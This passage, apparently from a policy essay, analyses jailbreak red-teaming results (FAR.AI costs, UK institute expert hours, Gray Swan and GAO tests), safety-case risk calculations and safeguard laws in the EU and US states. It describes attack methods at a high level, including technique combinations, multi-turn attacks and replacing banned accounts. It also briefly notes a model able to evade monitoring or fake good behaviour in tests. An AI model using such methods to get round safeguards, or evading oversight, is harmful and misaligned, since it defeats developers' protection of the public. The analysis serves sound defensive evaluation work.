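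FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 among 1,000 random combinations, so the share that would work is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, an attacker would have to try about 333 combinations on average. FAR.AI used the same reasoning to estimate that finding a jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 on average. Some attackers would spend less, since at a rate of 0.3% about one in four would succeed within the first 100 combinations.

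Even at a rate below 0.3%, there could be many jailbreaks, since 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000. The trials were also not fully independent, because all the combinations drew on the same 67 techniques, and a filter that recognises one technique may stop every combination that includes it. If the 1,000 trials were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the limit would rise to 3%.

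The automated checks also add some uncertainty. People reviewed 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no real successes, so FAR.AI could not measure how often the checks would miss one from those companies' models.

The rule also applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI tried, which used fixed prompts. FAR.AI left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, such as the automated attack that the British government's AI Security Institute used to break Constitutional Classifiers. Those attacks cost more to run but can work better against strong defences.

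Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tested 15 models and found that success rates can change substantially when an attack continues over several messages. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. With longer attacks, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%, a much wider gap between the two models. Three Amazon models, however, resisted the longer attacks better than the short ones.

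Test results also become outdated when the safeguards change. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic retrained the biology filter to block far fewer requests.

### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They needed about 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for a model released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak.

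The institute nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

Seven hours of work would not stop a determined group, but the increase shows that safeguards can improve quickly. It is less clear how typical that improvement is, because the comparison covers only two models and the institute does not name their developers.

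The strength of a model's safeguards also depends on the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took his team at the institute about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have built extra filters for biology, and the institute points out that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to block without hindering legitimate users. Safeguards also differ between developers, so one company's recent model might take 30 minutes to break and another's 5 hours.

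Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge, and his team's attacks have improved along with companies' defences. A safeguard that takes today's experts seven hours to break might have taken experts two years ago much longer.

More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The correlation was slightly positive, but capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands disguised requests that its less capable filter does not. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

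Later results fit that conclusion. Timm and colleagues found that in biology, Grok 4.5 resisted all ten of the tester's combinations that had been universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. In Cisco's tests, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of longer attacks by about 45 percentage points. Someone using an app built on that model would probably not know whether the developer had turned it on.

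### Newer comparisons

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. As of December 2026, the rates were 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with a chemical weapon would have an even chance of at least one success after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Gemini.

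The gap between the two companies is much smaller in Gray Swan's test than in FAR.AI's. This doesn't show that Google has caught up, because Gray Swan tested newer models and counted a single harmful answer as a success, rather than requiring a universal jailbreak. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, attackers broke all 24 models at least once, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.3% to 11.4%.

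Grok may also have improved. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security company's ranking based on its own tests, places Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. This is weak evidence about universal jailbreaks, because FAR.AI defined and tested those in its own way.

None of these rankings counts the harmless requests that a system blocks. In FAR.AI's test, a model that refused everything would tie with Fable 5 for first place. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out dual-use work such as virology and penetration testing, where filters burden professionals most.

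### What cost and time leave out

A cheap jailbreak is not very dangerous if the answers are useless. FAR.AI required answers to be specific enough for an expert to assess, but it did not check whether they were correct or gave any uplift. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most capable models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, so safety can't depend on jailbroken models giving wrong answers. The price of finding a jailbreak also has to be considered alongside a measure of its severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on two such measures, Anthropic's draft scale and a similar one that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November.

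But an attacker may need much less than a universal jailbreak. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes covert tests of AI platforms in *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), investigators got a feasible plan from each of the four platforms in under 12 hours. Two of the plans were for a bombing and two were for an attack on the electrical grid.

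GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan, and it tried only one scenario on each, so its results can't be used to rank the platforms. The results show that a system can resist universal jailbreaks and still help with a single plan. The tests took place in the spring, before Fable 5 was released, so they are not evidence about that model.

FAR.AI's prices also cover only what the companies charge for using their models. They leave out the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's software, the attacker's time, and the risk of getting caught. That risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a search takes 100 harmful requests on a weak model and 2,500 on a strong one, and both companies close an account after one in every 100 such requests. The attacker would lose one account on average with the weak model and 25 with the strong one. Each ban also gives the company a chance to study the attack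 and block it. A safeguard that slows attackers down therefore makes account bans more effective, and neither the dollar figures nor the institute's hours include this benefit.

### The weakest available model

An attacker who can't break one model can try another. The price that matters to the attacker is

lowest cost = the smallest cost of breaking any available model that is good enough for the task.

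In FAR.AI's second estimate, the lowest cost of breaking a model's safeguards on explosives was $164, for Grok 4.5. That minimum would have been the same if Anthropic had made Fable 5 a hundred times harder to break. This limits what any one company's safeguards can achieve against harms that several models can help with.

The results for biology look better, because none of the random combinations was a universal jailbreak for any of the four models. But attackers can use other models. FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to draft harmful requests and to write the answers on which it based its grading in all five domains. It did not check whether those answers were correct.

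Attackers planning simpler crimes have even more chatbots to choose from. ASIS International reports that when the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as people planning violence, eight of ten leading chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time.

Strong safeguards still matter for tasks that only the strongest models can do, such as finding the hardest software flaws. This protection lasts only until other developers catch up. The UK institute cites estimates from 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. It calls the delay that safeguards can provide an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can repair flaws and governments can prepare. An attacker who tries several models also gives more companies a chance to notice, although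 a ban at one company does not close the attacker's accounts at the others.

Only the developers of the models with the weakest safeguards can raise the lowest cost of a break, which is the best argument for a shared minimum such as FAR.AI's. If Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched the other two models in July, the lowest cost of breaking the safeguards on explosives among the four would have risen from $164 to more than $14,200.

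## How developers and lawmakers try to show that safeguards are enough

FAR.AI's prices and the UK institute's hours measure how hard a safeguard is to break. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to estimate how much harm will follow, which depends on how many people will try, how long they will persist and what they can do with the answers. A safety case must combine all of this in one argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes two ways to make this argument about misuse. A developer can argue that the model is too weak to help with serious harm. Once the model is capable enough to help, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

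*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument from safeguards in full for an imaginary company. The company wants to show that its assistant adds no more than a set amount of risk, such as a number of expected deaths a year. It considers attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

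### From testers' hours to expected harm

The company starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of such a project. A red team tries to get the model to answer them, and the company records how long each tester takes to get the first answer, the second and so on. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as a model without safeguards would give).

Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the company lets testers continue and adds the time they would have spent replacing banned accounts. A separate team measures how long a replacement takes by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If a tester needs ten hours to get five answers and would have lost two accounts, each of which takes six hours to replace, the company records 22 hours.

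The next step turns hours into harm:

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × *P*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a successful one and *P* the average chance of success, given how long attackers are willing to work. The company calculates this for a world without its assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

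Safeguards lower *P* by using up attackers' time. If an attacker can use *Q* answers a day and needs *E*(*r*) days to get *r* answers past the safeguards, then

chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards = chance after *r*/*Q* days without them.

For example, suppose an attacker can use two answers a day, and the safeguards add a day of work to each answer. Sixty answers would take 30 days with an unguarded model and 90 days with the guarded one. An attacker who gives up before then gets fewer answers, so the safeguards don't have to be unbreakable if few attackers would work for 90 days.

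A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because *E*(*r*) stops growing with the number of answers. Seven hours of searching adds almost nothing to a project that lasts months. Bans and repairs can restore the delay by forcing the attacker to search again. The imaginary company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours using any jailbreaks it has found.

After release, far more people will look for jailbreaks than work on any red team, so the company keeps testing. Its red team searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would, and the company feeds the results into the same calculation. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and leave each developer to work out how quickly it can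 respond.

### When a jailbreak becomes public

An invented example shows why the response time matters so much. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some serious harm, and an unprotected model would let 20 more of them succeed than would otherwise. If the safeguards stop 95% of that added success, then

added successes per year = 1,000 × 2% × 5% = 1.

The company has set itself a limit of two a year, so it can release the model. Then someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and until the company fixes it the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. If the jailbreak works for *d* days, the total for the year is

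added successes = 1 + 19 × *d* ÷ 365.

| Days the jailbreak works | Added successes that year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.4 |
| 19 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 2.6 |
| 73 | 4.8 |
| 365 | 20.0 |

The company has a total of 19 days a year to notice such jailbreaks, build fixes and deploy them, so taking a month to respond to one would be too slow. If ten appeared in a year, the company would have an average of less than two days for each. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it expected a public universal jailbreak to be available for at most 73 days a year, which is the figure in the table.

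If the safeguards normally stopped 99% of the added success instead of 95%, the usual figure would fall from 1 to 0.2, but the allowance would rise only from 19 days to 33. Once a jailbreak is public, the speed of the response matters more than how well the filters worked beforehand.

This calculation assumes that attackers benefit at once. If nobody could finish the project with fewer than 30 days of unrestricted help, the first 30 days would add no successes and the company would have 49 days to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a similar delay using their own example figures, and found that risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. But attackers keep what they learned before a fix, and someone who was nearly finished may not need the model any more.

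The delay also depends on the kind of harm. The researchers acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time to harms that take only a few requests, and they leave that problem to future work. Because one working exploit can be enough for an attack, the safety case suits OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology filters much better than their cybersecurity filters.

### What the estimate depends on

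Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their risk model and three more behind the simulation. They say that some of the six are false, but argue that a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. In their finished argument, the evidence that the nine assumptions are conservative is "expert assessment".

The number of attackers is the hardest input to check. The estimate is proportional to it, so increasing the example's 1,000 attempts a year to 10,000 raises the added successes from one to ten. To offset an error of that size, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of the added success. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak does not attract more attackers. If one doubled the rate of attempts, the 19 days would shrink to about nine.

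The researchers reply that their toy model has highly uncertain inputs, but that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They recommend erring on the side of overstating the risk, but not so far that the evaluations keep "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason. Their defence is strongest when the model is used to compare two choices. For example, halving the response time halves the extra harm from a public jailbreak, however many attackers there are. Their defence is weaker when the model is used to show that risk is below a fixed limit, because the result can then depend on the guess about attackers.

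Red-teamers also have some advantages over real attackers and some disadvantages. The imaginary company makes its test harsher than real life by letting testers start with the easiest requests and telling them whether each answer is correct. It hires skilled people, pays them for success, gives them no shares in the company and drops those who do much worse than their colleagues. But testers can't break the law to get a new account, so experts have to estimate how much that would help an attacker. The company may also have to give testers less dangerous substitutes for the real requests, in which case it must show that its safeguards treat both alike.

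These replies work fairly well for novices, since a skilled, well-paid tester probably finds jailbreaks faster than most novices do. They don't cover expert attackers, because the safety case includes a separate claim that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices. Anthropic could not have relied on that claim for Claude Fable 5, because it widened that model's biology filter partly out of concern about well-resourced groups.

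Rare catastrophes cause a different problem, because their risk is hard to judge from an average. An average of one added success a year is consistent with a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. Damage can vary far more than the number of successes. If one success in 1,000 killed a million people and the rest killed nobody, the average would be 1,000 deaths a year, but most centuries would have none. No period without a catastrophe, however long, could confirm that estimate, and an expert who put the chance at one in 10,000 would estimate 100 deaths a year instead.

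The model represents damage by a single average, *D*, and the paper's only protection against a bad guess is again to guess high. A company worried that averaging over many small harms obscures an enormous one could set a second limit on the chance of any very large disaster, though it would still have to guess that chance.

Another claim in the safety case that looks weaker now than in 2025 is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The researchers supported it partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, which makes that inability harder to assume.

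The other claim is that the safeguards will stay on. The evidence is the company's own commitments and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. But safeguards can also lapse without outside interference, as happened with the gap that left Anthropic's contractor exchanges unfiltered. A developer can look for such gaps with little effort by checking its logs for traffic that no filter examined.

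### The UK institute's principles

Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, and their safety case follows a more general procedure that the institute had published a few months earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the others working over time.
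3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming and automated attacks.
4. Plan how to test them again as new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in the first step.

The first step gives developers a requirement they can test. A usage policy that bans cyberattacks is a rule for customers, so nobody can test whether a filter meets it. The institute suggests rewriting it as a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks. If a developer also specifies which attackers the safeguards must stop, it can no longer present a test against amateurs as evidence about criminal groups.

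The institute wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence, and it encourages developers to publish their justification, redacted if necessary. It sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so a company could follow all five steps and still accept more risk than others would.

The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the risk calculation as one possible approach and mentions others, such as showing that the model is too weak to be dangerous or repairing critical systems in advance to prepare society for misuse. In the worked example, repairs that halved an attacker's chance of success would also halve the added harm, even on days when a jailbreak worked.

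### What the law asks for

Of the four main sets of Western rules for frontier developers, only the European code of practice calls for a company to show that its safeguards are strong enough. The laws in California and New York mainly require a company to publish its approach and follow it, and Illinois's law adds an outside check on whether the company did so.

| Rules | What a large developer must do about safeguards | Who checks whether they work |
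|---|---|---|
| European code of practice | Justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, using its own criteria | The EU's AI Office receives the full justification |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and summarise its risk assessments | Nobody outside the company has to |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | A new state office oversees developers but has no fixed standard to apply |
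| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | An auditor checks whether the company complied |

None of them contains pass marks like those in China's standard.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, or by other means. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with models in this class.

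A company that signs the code first defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model or someone gets around the safeguards. This margin applies to the whole risk decision, not just to what a filter blocks. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before putting the model on the market.

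The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks. By the time of release, the company gives the AI Office a report with no redactions except those required by national security law. It can take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version first.

This report is close to a safety case. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, compare the risks with and without safeguards, and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. A company that used the risk model could state, for example, that its justification fails if a public jailbreak lasts more than 19 days. If one of these conditions is met, the company must update the report. It must also send a new version at least every six months for its most capable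 models, with some exceptions.

In most cases, the code also has companies give independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found a fault that was invisible while the classifiers were on, which shows why this access is useful.

The main weakness is that each company writes the criteria for judging itself. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, point out that European law specifies a loose set of risks but not which tests count as meaningful evidence about them. They ran 18 models through questions from 19 public safety tests, rewording each question in several ways. When they counted only a model's worst answer to each question instead of averaging its answers, scores fell by 14 to 37 points out of 100. Two companies could therefore both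 follow the code and report very different safety scores for the same model.

The value of the reports depends heavily on how closely the AI Office reads them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, examine models or order recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said there were too few of them, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

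### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and review the "adequacy of mitigations" before release. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

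The law requires a company to have a way of judging adequacy but doesn't define "adequate". A framework could comply whether it accepted one added success a year or 100. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

Publication still has legal force, because a company must follow its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If it promised to retest its filters every month and didn't, it would break the law. The same rule gives companies a reason to promise little. A promise to respond to jailbreaks "promptly" is much harder to break than a promise to respond within 19 days, but it is also less useful for judging the safeguards.

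The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harms in the earlier cases, including Adam Raine's death, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and Grok's sexualised images. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

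The law also excludes information that anyone could get in much the same form from a public source "other than a foundation model". This is a legal version of uplift, but the comparison leaves out what rival models provide, which Anthropic pointed to after the Amazon report.

Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. An incident counts only if someone has suffered harm, except in certain cases where a model deceives its own developer. A company therefore doesn't have to report a public universal jailbreak that nobody is known to have used, although in the worked example each day the jailbreak remains available adds to the risk. The European code comes closer to covering such cases because near misses are among its grounds for updating a report.

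New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists nearly the same contents for the framework as in California, including the review of whether safeguards are adequate. The law firm Davis Polk notes that companies have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. Depending on how the office uses that power, New York could eventually require more detailed evidence than California does, which may be a bigger difference than the reporting deadline.

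### Outside audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a year later. An earlier version of California's bill would have required audits from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. California's final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors.

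Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the main rules for audits under the state's frontier AI law. The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit report covers whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations, and its internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each.

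Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure towards verification by outsiders. That description is accurate for checking whether a company does what it says. An auditor could ask for the test results behind a published figure, or check whether classifiers ran on all the traffic they were supposed to cover. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents, though the company may require them to read the documents on its premises.

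But the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, and the company decides how strict its framework is. Suppose one company promises to fix public jailbreaks within 10 days and takes 12, while another promises to fix them "in a reasonable time" and takes 60. The auditor would have to consider reporting a deviation for the first company but might find none for the second, even though its users had five times as long to misuse the model.

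The burden on legitimate users gets little attention in any of these rules. The European code's introduction encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical abilities. California and Illinois require a framework to cover ten subjects, but false alarms aren't among them, so a company could satisfy an Illinois auditor even if its filter blocked every virologist.

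### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The news site Transformer describes three major proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

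Requiring approval before release would be the largest change from the state laws, under which a regulator checks whether a company followed its own plan. The regulator would instead have to decide whether a particular model's safeguards were good enough. It would need a standard for that decision, and the developers' safety cases would probably be its main evidence. The new Congress meets in January 2027 with Democrats in control of both houses, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature.

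A federal law could also replace some state requirements if a state accepts it as equivalent. Illinois will accept federal rules as equivalent only if they include independent audits. The California and New York laws don't have this condition, according to Morrison Foerster.
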